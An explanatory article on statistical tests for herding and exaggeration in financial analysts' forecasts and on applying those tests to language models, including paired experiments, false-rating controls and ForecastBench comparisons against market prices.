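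Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American analysts' earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found that analysts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information rather than herd. Naujoks and colleagues found the same in Germany between 1994 and 2005, where about 60% of forecasts were either above both the consensus and the reported earnings or below both. Overshooting was stronger for companies that more analysts followed. It appeared even in forecasts for the Neuer Markt, the German exchange for young technology companies, during the boom that many people blamed on herding.

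One weakness of the test is that it assumes forecasts do not affect earnings. If a company adjusts its accounts to land on the consensus, nearly every forecast above the consensus will be too high and nearly every one below it too low, even if all the analysts are honest. Some of the measured exaggeration could therefore come from the companies. Naujoks and colleagues also point out that a naive forecaster, who starts from the last reported figure and adjusts too slowly, can appear to herd without imitating anyone.

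### Measuring the distortion

Zitzewitz's method uses the size of each miss, which *S* leaves out because it only counts forecasts. A researcher plots each forecast as a point, with the distance from the consensus to the forecast on the horizontal axis and the distance from the consensus to the outcome on the vertical axis, then fits a straight line to the points.

If an analyst's private view differs from the consensus by *d*, the published forecast differs from it by *kd* and the outcome by *hd* on average. The slope of the line is therefore *h*/*k*. A slope of 1 means the analyst used the right weight. The slope is above 1 if the forecasts moved too little from the consensus and below 1 if they moved too far. In the earnings example, the model moved five cents from the consensus when its information justified about twelve, so the slope is 2.46.

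Zitzewitz estimated that American analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.42. An analyst whose information justified a forecast four cents from the consensus would therefore publish one nearly ten cents from it.

The table shows the results the two tests would give for the invented forecasters over many companies, assuming that errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and that the consensus typically misses by 20 cents.

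| Forecaster | Private error | Right weight (*h*) | Actual weight (*k*) | Distance from consensus | *S* | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 cents | 0.10 | 0.20 | 13 cents | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 10 cents | 0.80 | 0.60 | 13 cents | 0.35 | 1.33 |
| Earnings model | 30 cents | 0.31 | 0.125 | 5 cents | 0.38 | 2.46 |

Both tests separate Anna from Ben. They rank Ben and the earnings model differently because *S* also depends on how unpredictable earnings remain after the forecaster has used all the available information.

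Chen and Jiang ran a count and a regression on 1.37 million forecasts by 5,306 analysts from 1985 to 2001. Both methods showed that, on average, analysts gave too much weight to their private information. They overweighted it more when it was more favourable than the consensus, and overweighted it less, or even herded, when it was less favourable. They were more likely to lean towards the favourable figure if their employer later handled a share or bond issue for the company.

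That pattern suggests a deliberate choice, as does the finding that analysts exaggerated more for heavily traded shares, where the possible commissions are larger. The main alternative explanation is overconfidence, and the slope alone can't distinguish an analyst who knowingly exaggerates from one who honestly overrates their own research. Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives mattered more than psychological bias, but acknowledged that their measures of incentives are indirect.

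### Bold forecasts and market reactions

Other researchers sort forecasts by the direction of the analyst's revision. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies a forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. It classifies all other forecasts as herding. If an analyst previously forecast $2.20 and the consensus is $2.00, a new forecast of $2.30 or $1.90 is bold, and one of $2.10 is herding.

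They found that bold forecasts were more accurate. Analysts with a good record, long experience or a large employer were more likely to make them, and analysts who followed many industries were less likely to. This is compatible with the evidence that analysts exaggerate, even though exaggeration makes a forecast less accurate, because people with better information have more reason to be bold. Ben herds and Anna exaggerates, but his forecasts are still slightly further from the consensus than hers, and they miss by 10 cents on average while hers miss by 20.

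The label "herding" is misleading here, because it would apply to an analyst who sensibly lowers a forecast from $2.20 to $2.10 after learning only that well-informed colleagues expect $2.00. Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan, in *Balancing Act*, studied a setting where analysts have an obvious reason to defer in this way. When a group of banks lends to a company, the banks receive private financial information, and their analysts seem to benefit from it. After such loans, analysts at other firms became more likely to move their forecasts towards those of the lenders' analysts. The herders' forecasts became more accurate, but share prices responded less to them, presumably because they contained less new information. The herders also became more accurate about the other companies they followed, which suggests that they had saved effort for work where they could add more.

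Jegadeesh and Kim used share prices to test for herding in recommendations such as "buy" and "sell", which can't be checked against a reported figure. In their model, an analyst who is penalized for departing from the consensus will do so only with strong evidence. Investors who understand this will respond more to a revision that moves away from the consensus than to one that moves towards it. If analysts benefit from departing from the consensus, investors should respond more to revisions that move towards it.

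Emory Business, a publication of the school where Jegadeesh teaches, reports the results for 71,555 revisions between 1993 and 2005. Share prices rose 1.75% relative to the market on the day of an upgrade towards the consensus and 2.15% on the day of an upgrade away from it. They fell 2.4% on a downgrade towards the consensus and 4% on a downgrade away from it. This suggests that analysts herd in their recommendations, especially when the news is bad, and that investors allow for it. Prices did not return to their earlier level in the following months, which they would have done if investors had been misled.

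The test assumes that investors correctly judge how much information a revision contains. They might react strongly to a lone downgrade because it attracts more attention. The lack of a later correction suggests that attention alone doesn't explain the reaction, but the evidence for herding is still less direct than a comparison with actual earnings.

### So do analysts herd?

Much of the disagreement about herding comes from using the word for different things. Analysts do influence one another. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts* (Cohn and Juergens, 2014) estimates that when one analyst issues a forecast a cent above another's, the other raises theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. But analysts would also do this if they were learning from one another, and Cohn and Juergens found no support for herding or anti-herding driven by career concerns.

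Analysts can also have an incentive to herd without herding overall, if overconfidence or the wish for attention pushes them more strongly to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for an incentive to herd by using mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment, because a merger can change how many analysts follow a company. In the theory behind the test, adding forecasters makes forecasts less spread out only if each forecaster wants to be close to the others. The results strongly supported such an incentive.

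Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, model analysts who have an incentive to herd but also tend to overrate their own information. Using forecasts from 2007 to 2025, they tested whether an analyst's latest revision predicted the remaining error. The same analysts, covering the same companies, revised their earnings forecasts too little and their capital spending forecasts too much. They suggest that investors check earnings forecasts quickly and closely, so wishful thinking about earnings harms an analyst more. This test compares forecasts with the analyst's own earlier view instead of the consensus, so it doesn't directly contradict the evidence of overshooting.

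Different tests can give different answers on the same data. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt examined forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar between 1995 and 2024. A test of whether forecasters who had been above the consensus later revised downwards suggested herding in 86% of cases. When the test used an older consensus, which forecasters were more certain to have seen, only 44% of the results were statistically significant. A regression based on forecast errors, closely related to the overshoot test, found herding in 18% of cases, exaggeration in 31% and neither in 51%.

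Random error can explain part of this conflict. A forecast that is too high by accident is usually followed by a lower one, which looks like a move towards the consensus. The same accident makes the original forecast overshoot, which looks like exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views, noise and individual error.

Recent work sorts the forecasts instead of asking what the average analyst does. Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, started with 148 public signals, including companies' accounts, share prices and other analysts' forecasts. They reduced these to 12 and used a clustering method to group earnings revisions by the weight that each signal seemed to receive. They identified five main types:

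- "quant" forecasts rely more on companies' accounts;
- "herder" forecasts give more weight to other analysts;
- "contrarian" forecasts give other analysts negative weight;
- "independent" forecasts give little weight to any of the public signals;
- "sundry" forecasts have no clear pattern.

Adding an independent forecast improved the accuracy of the consensus four times as much as adding a quant forecast. For a typical company, adding a type of forecast that the consensus lacked helped 44% more than adding a type it already included. Only 6.7% of analysts who covered three companies in a quarter used the same type for all three.

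A "herder" forecast in this scheme gives other analysts a lot of weight, which may be the right amount. Weibels, in *A Taxonomy of Analyst Forecasting Behavior*, comes closer to measuring excess weight by comparing analysts' share-price targets with a machine-learning benchmark. Herding in those targets increased with uncertainty and career risk, and was associated with lower accuracy. Given both studies, neither "analysts herd" nor "analysts exaggerate" is probably true of the whole profession. The evidence favours herding in recommendations, but for earnings forecasts made up to about 2005 it favours exaggeration on average, because a count and a regression agree on large samples.

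### Applying the tests to a language model

The overshoot count and the regression need only three numbers for each question: the consensus in the model's prompt, the model's answer and the outcome. They don't require a blind estimate. A researcher could ask a model about several hundred companies before they report, save each prompt and wait for the results. If the model always made the mistake in the earnings example, with a true *S* of 0.38, about 140 independent forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice, the researcher would need more, because companies that report in the same quarter often have the same surprises. Asking ten models about one company doesn't provide ten independent tests either.

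Wang and colleagues asked 13 models for earnings forecasts. When the models adjusted the analysts' average instead of forecasting directly, more of their answers fell within the range of analysts' forecasts, but their errors grew. These results don't show whether the adjustments were too small or too large. A regression of the actual earnings surprises on the models' adjustments would show this, and Wang and colleagues collected the kinds of data needed to run it.

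Several assumptions could fail, including that the forecaster's best estimate has no bias related to the consensus. General optimism cancels out of *S*, and the regression's intercept absorbs it. But a model that overestimates analysts' accuracy will give their forecasts too much weight by mistake, and the tests will count this as herding. With human analysts, researchers can check whether the distortion grows with the rewards for it, as Chen and Jiang did. A model has no clients or commissions, so a low *S* would show that it gave its own information too little weight but not why.

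Forecasts might respond too little or too much to news for purely statistical reasons, although economists usually attribute this pattern to human psychology. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) studies earnings forecasts from standard machine-learning methods that use *regularisation*, which limits how strongly a model responds to its data so that it doesn't fit noise. Regularisation and noisy data can together produce the same pattern.

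Language models also give different answers when asked the same question twice. If the earnings model's answers varied randomly by about five cents from run to run, its slope would fall from 2.46 to 1.10 and its *S* would rise from 0.38 to 0.49, so its herding would almost disappear from both tests. The random variation pushes answers away from the consensus, which offsets the model's tendency to stay too close to it. A single answer would then be about the right distance from the consensus on average, as the tests indicate, but the model would still consistently give its own evidence too little weight. Averaging ten runs for each company would restore most of the signal, with a slope of 2.19 and an *S* of 0.40.

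Memorised outcomes are a more serious problem. A model that remembers the reported earnings and repeats them with small random errors would get a slope near 1 and an *S* near one half, as an honest forecaster would. Partial memory can instead look like severe herding. If the model's answers always fell halfway between the consensus and the true result, none would overshoot, so *S* would be zero and the slope would be 2.

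Asking about events after the model's training prevents this, as does inventing the companies. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) checked search engines, company filings and news archives for the names of its invented assets and allowed no exact matches. Invented companies have no real earnings, so the experimenter has to generate the outcomes too. The advantage is that an experimenter who sets the accuracy of both the consensus and the other evidence knows in advance how much weight each should get. But a model may behave differently with invented companies than with real ones.

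### An advisor that copies exactly

Both tests check whether forecasters distort information they have. A model that can't extract any information from the filing has none to distort, so if it repeats the analysts' average, it is echoing them but not herding.

The tests would also have nothing to measure if every answer equaled the consensus, because no forecasts would fall above or below it and the regression would have no variation on its horizontal axis. If the model disguised its copying by randomly adding or subtracting about a cent, the true slope would be zero, which indicates extreme exaggeration. With 200 forecasts, the estimate would be too imprecise to establish even that.

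A model that can extract useful information from the filing but always returns the analysts' $2.00 publishes the same numbers as a model with nothing to contribute. The first model is herding as much as a forecaster can, because it gives that information no weight. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what each would have answered without the consensus.

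## How can one test whether a model copied, and what do tests on financial estimates show?

A researcher can rarely find out what a human analyst would have forecast without seeing the consensus. This is easier with a language model, because the researcher can ask it the same question in two separate conversations and include the consensus in only one.

### The paired experiment

For the earnings example, the experiment has three steps.

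1. Give the model the filing and ask for a forecast. Repeat this in, say, ten fresh conversations and average the answers. The result is the blind estimate, $2.40.
2. Give the model the same filing and the same question, and add the analysts' average of $2.00. Repeat this ten times too. The average of the shown answers is $2.05.
3. Divide the distance the model moved by the distance between the blind and supplied estimates:

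weight = (shown answer − blind answer) / (supplied estimate − blind answer).

Here the weight is −0.35 / −0.40 = 0.875. It would be negative if the model moved away from the supplied estimate, and above 1 if the model moved past it.

Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance on the result. If the model's answers vary by about five cents from run to run, one shown answer could easily be $2.00 or $2.10, which would give a weight of 1.00 or 0.75. Averaging ten runs reduces the typical error to 1.6 cents, or about 0.04 in the weight.

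Fresh conversations matter because a model behaves differently when it can see its first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was still visible, and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". A researcher who asks for a forecast and then reveals the consensus in the same conversation will therefore probably underestimate how much weight the model gives the consensus. That design is still useful for predicting what happens when a user mentions the consensus halfway through a chat.

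### Random changes and near-ties

The weight becomes unreliable when the blind estimate is close to the supplied one. Suppose that for another company the model's blind estimate is $3.02, the analysts' average is $3.00, and the model answers $3.05 when shown that average. The model has moved three cents, perhaps by chance, but the formula gives a weight of 0.03 / −0.02 = −1.5.

A few such cases can badly distort an average. If a third company has a weight of 0.70, the plain average of 0.875, 0.70 and −1.5 is 0.03, which looks like complete independence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which measures how people respond to advice, reduces this problem by fitting a single weight to all the cases at once. This is equivalent to averaging the individual weights, counting each in proportion to the squared gap between the first answer and the advice. If the third company's gap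 is 20 cents, the gaps are 40, 20 and 2 cents, in the same order, and the pooled weight is 0.84.

As a check, the same study drops cases with a gap of less than five units and limits every remaining ratio to between 0 and 1. This is simpler, but the limits can make a model seem influenced when it isn't. If a model ignores the consensus, its ratios will scatter around zero, and replacing the negative ones with zero leaves a positive average.

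Random error in the blind estimate can make a model appear to copy when it doesn't, because the formula uses that estimate to calculate both the gap and the movement. If the blind estimate is too high by chance, the next answer will probably be lower, which looks like a move towards any consensus below the blind estimate. For example, if a model is unaffected by the analysts' consensus, its answers vary by five cents, and the true gaps are ten cents, the pooled weight with one run per company would be 5² / (10² + 5²) = 0.20 instead of zero. With ten blind runs per company, it would be about 0.02. Using one set of blind runs to measure the gap and another to measure the movement removes the false weight.

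Verdicts such as "buy" or "option C" have no distance to measure, so many studies count how often a model changes its answer. That count includes changes that would have happened anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, then returned to 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. The copies changed 47% of their answers after seeing the other copies' answers, but they also changed 37% when asked to reconsider without seeing anything new. Of the answers that stayed the same under simple reconsideration, 29% switched to one that another copy had given once the copies saw each other's answers.

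The 37% is high partly because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o was already inconsistent. The prompt's wording also affects the rate. In a separate check on difficult science questions, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt asked for an answer again, and 16.7% changed when it asked the model to reconsider. A control therefore needs the same instructions as the prompt that contains the consensus.

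### Why the model moved

A weight of 0.875 measures only how far the model moved. The researcher can learn more about why it moved by changing the supplied estimate or its description.

A useful variation is to supply a false analyst estimate. Suppose the prompt says that analysts expect $2.80, which is as far above the blind estimate as $2.00 is below it. If the model answers $2.75, it gives the false average the same weight of 0.875 and is probably following whatever figure it gets. If it answers $2.50, the weight is only 0.25, which suggests that the model recognized that the filing fits $2.00 better. Moving towards a false figure is not always a mistake, because the model cannot know that the researcher invented it. The clearest sign of echoing is a large move towards a figure that the filing contradicts.

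Supplying false answers also helps separate copying from confusion. A model that abandons a correct answer after reading a wrong one might have become less certain and picked something else. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 51 cases in which a model dropped a correct answer after a message from a supposed teammate. In 49 of them, the model adopted the teammate's specific wrong answer. None of the 51 cases involved a yes-or-no question, where any changed answer would have matched the teammate's.

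Another control keeps the $2.00 but describes it as a random number. If the model still moves four cents towards it, a weight of 0.10 comes from the number's presence alone, and the remaining 0.775 depends on its being the analysts' average.

This control needs more than one prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested for anchoring with 2,430 combinations of model, question, system prompt, size of the number, way of mentioning it and treatment of outliers. On its scale, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above one, so a researcher could have found strong anchoring or none, depending on which reasonable combination they chose. The paper therefore recommends fixing the prompts and models in advance, or reporting the results for all of them.

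The researcher can also tell the model how reliable the source is. A model that is weighing the source's answer should defer to it more when the stated reliability is higher, while a model that is only echoing might not. If the prompt is suitably worded, the researcher can calculate the correct response.

### Good advice and bad advice

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B. Each question had four options. In the prompt, they told the model which option an independent predictor had chosen, and that the predictor was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random.

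If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If another option is correct, the predictor names D with probability (1 − *r*)/3. A prediction of D should therefore multiply the model's odds on D by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). If the predictor is right 25% of the time, it is guessing, and its prediction should not change the model's odds because the factor is 1. At 95% the factor is 57. At 5% it is about 0.16, so the prediction is evidence against D.

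The researchers chose questions and options so that, without a hint, the models' probability of picking the named option was spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100%. The table compares how often the models picked that option with how often they should have if they believed the description. The second column comes from the formula and assumes an even spread.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct use of the prediction | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
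|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 22% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% (guessing) | 49% | 85% | 72% |
| 50% | 68% | 87% | 72% |
| 75% | 82% | 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 94% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

Both models followed a predictor that was guessing, and even one that was supposedly always wrong. Gemma also underused a good predictor, because its answers hardly depended on the stated accuracy. Qwen used the 95% predictor almost perfectly, but testing it with only that source would have made its judgment look better than it was.

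Both models could treat a hint as negative evidence. They moved away from an option when told that a professor thought it was *not* the answer, but had more trouble when the negative evidence was a percentage. They also moved slightly towards an option suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", and much further towards one suggested by the user's dog.

The stated accuracies were fictitious. The named option was correct on 44% of Qwen's questions and 40.5% of Gemma's, whatever the prompt said about the predictor. A model that strongly favoured a different answer had some reason to discount a claim of 100% accuracy. This may explain part of Gemma's shortfall, but it cannot explain why either model moved towards a predictor described as guessing.

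Larger models also misjudge advice, though not always in the same way. Kumaran and colleagues gave models advice with a stated accuracy, then compared the models' confidence with what it should have been given that accuracy. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that supported it. But they also tended to keep that answer too readily when they could see it. The same model can therefore appear to resist advice or follow it too easily, depending on whether the experiment shows its first answer.

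Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probabilities a model gave to different answers before it saw any advice. This let them distinguish overweighting the advice from underweighting the model's initial view, two errors that a single weight combines. A rational model would multiply its initial odds by a factor for the strength of the new evidence. The nine models they tested on arithmetic gave their initial odds too little weight, as if raising them to a power between 0.20 and 0.65 instead of 1.

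In one of their problems, 4 × 28 + 15, a faulty calculator reports 137 instead of 127. Suppose a model's blind odds are 9 to 1 in favour of 127 over 137, and the calculator's report should shift the odds by a factor of 4 towards 137. The model should still prefer 127, by 9 to 4. But if the blind odds are raised to the power 0.4, the 9 shrinks to about 2.4 and the model prefers 137, even though it gives the report the right weight.

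Kawada and Kellis also asked models to check proposed answers in separate conversations. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A model can often verify an answer that it could not have produced, so the blind condition would not have revealed this. A checking condition shows whether a model that adopted the supplied estimate could have rejected it.

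Kawada and Kellis found, across more than ten million trials, that advice of the same quality can help a weak model and harm a strong one. In the extreme case, if a model always copies a source that is right 70% of the time, it will also score 70%. That is an improvement for a model that scores 50% alone and a decline for one that scores 90%.

#### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

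Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that models use bad advice more readily than good advice. They had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 questions, then showed each model the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were divided, 15.6% of correct answers became wrong and 32.7% of wrong answers became correct. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose by 47 points, to 62.9%. When they all gave the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that became correct rose by only 19 points, to 51.5%.

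Part of the difference comes from the design. In the divided group, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimously correct therefore added three votes for the right answer, while making it unanimously wrong added five votes for one wrong answer and removed all three for the right one. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

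The averages combine two very different behaviours. Qwen2.5-7B adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether this corrected it (98%) or misled it (96%). Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored its peers' answers, with wrong ones misleading it in 18% of cases and correct ones correcting it in only 5%. Qwen therefore needs a safeguard against wrong peer answers, while Gemma would benefit from giving peer answers more weight.

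Hao and colleagues found the opposite imbalance when they used real answers from other copies of GPT-4o instead of invented ones. When at least one copy had the correct answer, about 33% of the wrong answers that had survived the control became correct, while about 24% of the correct ones became wrong, after adjusting for how many other copies supported the original answer. Including cases where no other copy had the correct answer would have made the comparison unfair, because this happened in half of the cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

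### Analysts' ratings kept, removed and falsified

The largest paired experiment on financial opinions is *Fin-Bias*. Hu and Zhao tested three versions of each report, in which the sentence stating the analyst's rating was kept, removed, or changed to state a false rating.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which the paper's tables call GPT-5, agreed with the analyst in 87.4% of cases, and stating the real rating raised that to 94.6%. Agreement was already so high that it could have risen by at most 12.6 points.

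The false ratings left much more room for GPT-5.1's answers to move, and it matched 33.5% of them. Some of these matches could be coincidences, but at most 12.6% of the blind answers could have matched the false rating, because the rest matched the analyst's real rating, which was always different. The false rating therefore raised the match rate by at least 33.5 − 12.6 = 20.9 points.

The same sums for two older open models show how badly the first comparison can mislead.

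| Model | Matched analyst, rating shown | Matched analyst, rating removed | Difference | Matched false rating | Least effect of false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 7 points | 33.5% | 21 points |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 18 points | 60.4% | 39 points |
| Gemma-7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 10 points | 11.5% | none |

Gemma-7B appeared more easily influenced than GPT-5.1 when judged by the real ratings, but the least easily influenced of all the models tested when judged by the false ones. Its 11.5% on the false ratings could be entirely due to coincidence.

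GPT-5.1 took some account of whether the report supported the rating. The real rating eliminated 7.2 of the 12.6 points of disagreement, or 57%. The false rating changed between 24% and 34% of the answers that had not already matched it. The difference may overstate how well the model distinguished supported ratings from unsupported ones, because it probably disagreed with the analyst mainly on close calls, where a slight influence is enough to change the answer.

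A model could resist a false rating without judging independently. Most of the real ratings were bullish, so most of the false ones had to be neutral or bearish, and a model with a strong tendency to answer "bullish" would resist them without weighing anything. A model might also resist the false rating by following the analyst's arguments, which remained in the report, rather than reaching its own view. Hu and Zhao tried removing opinionated sentences and retraining some models as well, but those experiments concern how to prevent herding rather than how to detect it.

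The averages for GPT-5.1 need a small correction. Weighting the paper's results for nine industries by the number of reports gives match rates of 93.2% and 84.7% instead of 94.6% and 87.4%. The real rating then adds 8.5 points and the false rating at least 18. The averages for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are consistent with their industry results.

#### Did independence make the ratings better?

Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with later share prices. They measured how each share performed over about 60 trading days after the report, adjusting for market movements. In each year, they labeled the best 30% bullish, the worst 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral. GPT-5.1's ratings were correct 33.0% of the time when it saw the analyst's rating and 33.6% when it did not. The analysts' own ratings were correct 33.1% of the time.

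A model that answered "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. Chance alone also explains the analysts' result. They rated 72.3% of shares bullish, 27.4% neutral and 0.3% bearish. If those ratings were unrelated to later returns, they would still have been correct 32.7% of the time (0.723 × 30% + 0.274 × 40% + 0.003 × 30%).

Neither the analysts nor GPT-5.1 showed much ability to predict these labels, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether judging independently improves accuracy. When the rating was removed, several open models' scores fell to around 27%, which Hu and Zhao interpret as a sign that the models had relied on the analyst. But any mixture of answers chosen without reading the reports would be expected to score between 30% and 40%. Either these models did worse than guessing, or something else lowered their scores, such as unreadable answers being counted as errors.

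A more informative comparison would use only the reports on which the model and the analyst disagreed, since independence makes no difference where they agreed. Going by the industry results, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on about 1,360 of 8,868 reports. The researchers could then test whether the shares it rated above the analyst's rating later outperformed those it rated below.

### Earnings forecasts that start from the consensus

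Wang and colleagues tested numerical forecasts, which are closer to the earnings example. They asked 13 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. The models either gave the forecast directly or gave an adjustment of up to three dollars in either direction, which the researchers added to the analysts' average.

Starting from the consensus raised the share of model forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error. At first sight, herding seems to have made the models less accurate.

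The experiment can't establish that, because even the direct prompt contained the consensus and described it as an anchor. The adjustment prompt also instructed the models to stay close to zero unless the filing gave strong evidence for a revision. The experiment therefore compared two sets of instructions for using the consensus, one of which called for the behaviour the researchers observed.

The models moved too far from the consensus to count as echoing it. The consensus is an average of the analysts' estimates, so a model that made no adjustment would always have forecast within the analysts' range. The models' adjustments put 40.5% of the forecasts outside it. That figure may exaggerate how far the models moved, because the range can be very narrow when few analysts follow a company, and with a single analyst any adjustment falls outside it.

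The increase in error is also difficult to interpret. Wang and colleagues give it as 10.8 without a unit. If the unit is dollars, the analysts' mean estimate must have missed by at least $7.80 on average, because no adjustment could exceed $3. Such estimates typically miss by cents, so a few extreme cases or a problem with units probably account for most of the figure.

Counting how often a model beat the analysts avoids this problem, because a huge error counts the same as a small one. When models started from the consensus, the share of cases in which they beat the median analyst rose by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The share in which they beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. A fall is expected if their forecasts moved toward the middle of the range, because such forecasts are seldom the closest to an unusual result.

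The paper does include a proper paired comparison for another task, in which the models scored companies by how well their shares would do after the filing. Because the question was about share prices, the models could use the analysts' expectations only as evidence and could not copy them as an answer. Adding these expectations to the filing left the average correlation between the scores and the actual returns practically unchanged, while adding a comparison of the company's accounts with those of other companies improved it.

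In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) tested how models use a consensus as evidence. She wrote artificial earnings announcements, keeping the company's reported earnings fixed while changing the consensus, so that the same result was sometimes better than expected and sometimes worse. She also varied the recent share price trend and the tone of a commentary that contained no information. In five of the six small models tested, the commentary's tone affected judgments of the announcements more than whether the company had beaten the consensus.

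The effect of beating the consensus ranged from almost zero to 87 percentage points. Some models may have failed to compare the two numbers, since the models' accuracy on a direct test of such comparisons ranged from 51% to 96%. A model that can't correctly compare $2.04 with the consensus may appear independent of the analysts in a paired experiment, because changing their forecast hardly changes its answer.

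## Do AI forecasters add anything to the market price they are shown?

Prediction markets allow a more direct test than earnings forecasts or share ratings, because the market price and the model's answer are both probabilities of the same event. A forecaster can score well by repeating the price, so the test measures its *added information*, which is how much the forecast would improve the predictions of someone who already has the price.

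### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices. The other half, the *market questions*, come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

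Each market question comes with a *shown price*, the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. ForecastBench calls this the freeze value. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two leaderboards that treat it differently. On the baseline leaderboard, models answer a simple prompt without tools or the price. On the tournament leaderboard, the institute's own models have the price in their prompts, and outside teams may add search, extra training or combinations of models. Outside teams receive the price with the questions but don't publish what they pass on to their models.

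The human forecasters also had the market price. In July 2024, the institute collected forecasts from 39 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One of them explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### What the price is worth to a model

The institute also ran a larger version of the paired experiment, in which some of its models answered identical questions twice, once with the market price and once without it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 runs, and the median gain was 15.66 points on the Brier Index, ForecastBench's 100-point scale.

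The index for market questions takes three steps.

1. Subtract the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error, which allows for the difficulty of each question. Call the average difference *D*.
2. Add *C*, the average squared error of the due-date price over all the market questions. On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.0769.
3. The index is 100 × (1 − √(*D* + *C*)).

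A perfect forecaster would score 100 on the index, and one who always answered 50% would score about 50. Submitting the due-date price gives *D* = 0 and an index of 72.26. The price shown in the prompt is ten days older and somewhat less accurate. On 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. Submitting the shown price unchanged therefore gives *D* = 0.0076 and an index of 70.93, which is the baseline for a forecaster who adds nothing to the prompt.

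| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the shown price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Submitting the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best AI system on market questions | 76.6 |

Without the price, the models did barely better than answering 50% every time. They had no access to news, so the price was almost their only information about events since their training. With the price, they still scored nearly three points less than they would have by copying it.

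That comparison is approximate, because the 70.93 applies to the whole pool of questions and the runs covered only part of it. But Alur and colleagues found the same pattern on 76 market questions. A model without search had a Brier score of 0.103 when it saw the price, while the price alone scored 0.096. These models moved away from the price when they had little to add, so they gave it too little weight.

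### How many entries beat the market?

Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus repeatedly resampled the questions to estimate how much the entry's average difference from the market could vary by chance. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After that correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

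Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the test uses the due-date price, which reflects ten more days of news. An entry that copied the shown price exactly would be expected to lose to the due-date price and, with enough questions, would join the 442. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the due-date price, and 204 scored no better than the shown price. Dominus didn't test how many of the other 69 could have beaten the shown price by luck.

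Two entries came close to beating the due-date price after correction. Cassi, a system from Cassi AI, had an average squared error 0.022 lower than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). To pass the correction on its own, an entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001.

Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked first among hundreds of entries on largely the same data. Testing an entry chosen this way makes luck look like skill, even if someone else chose it.

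### Three ways to compare a forecast with the price

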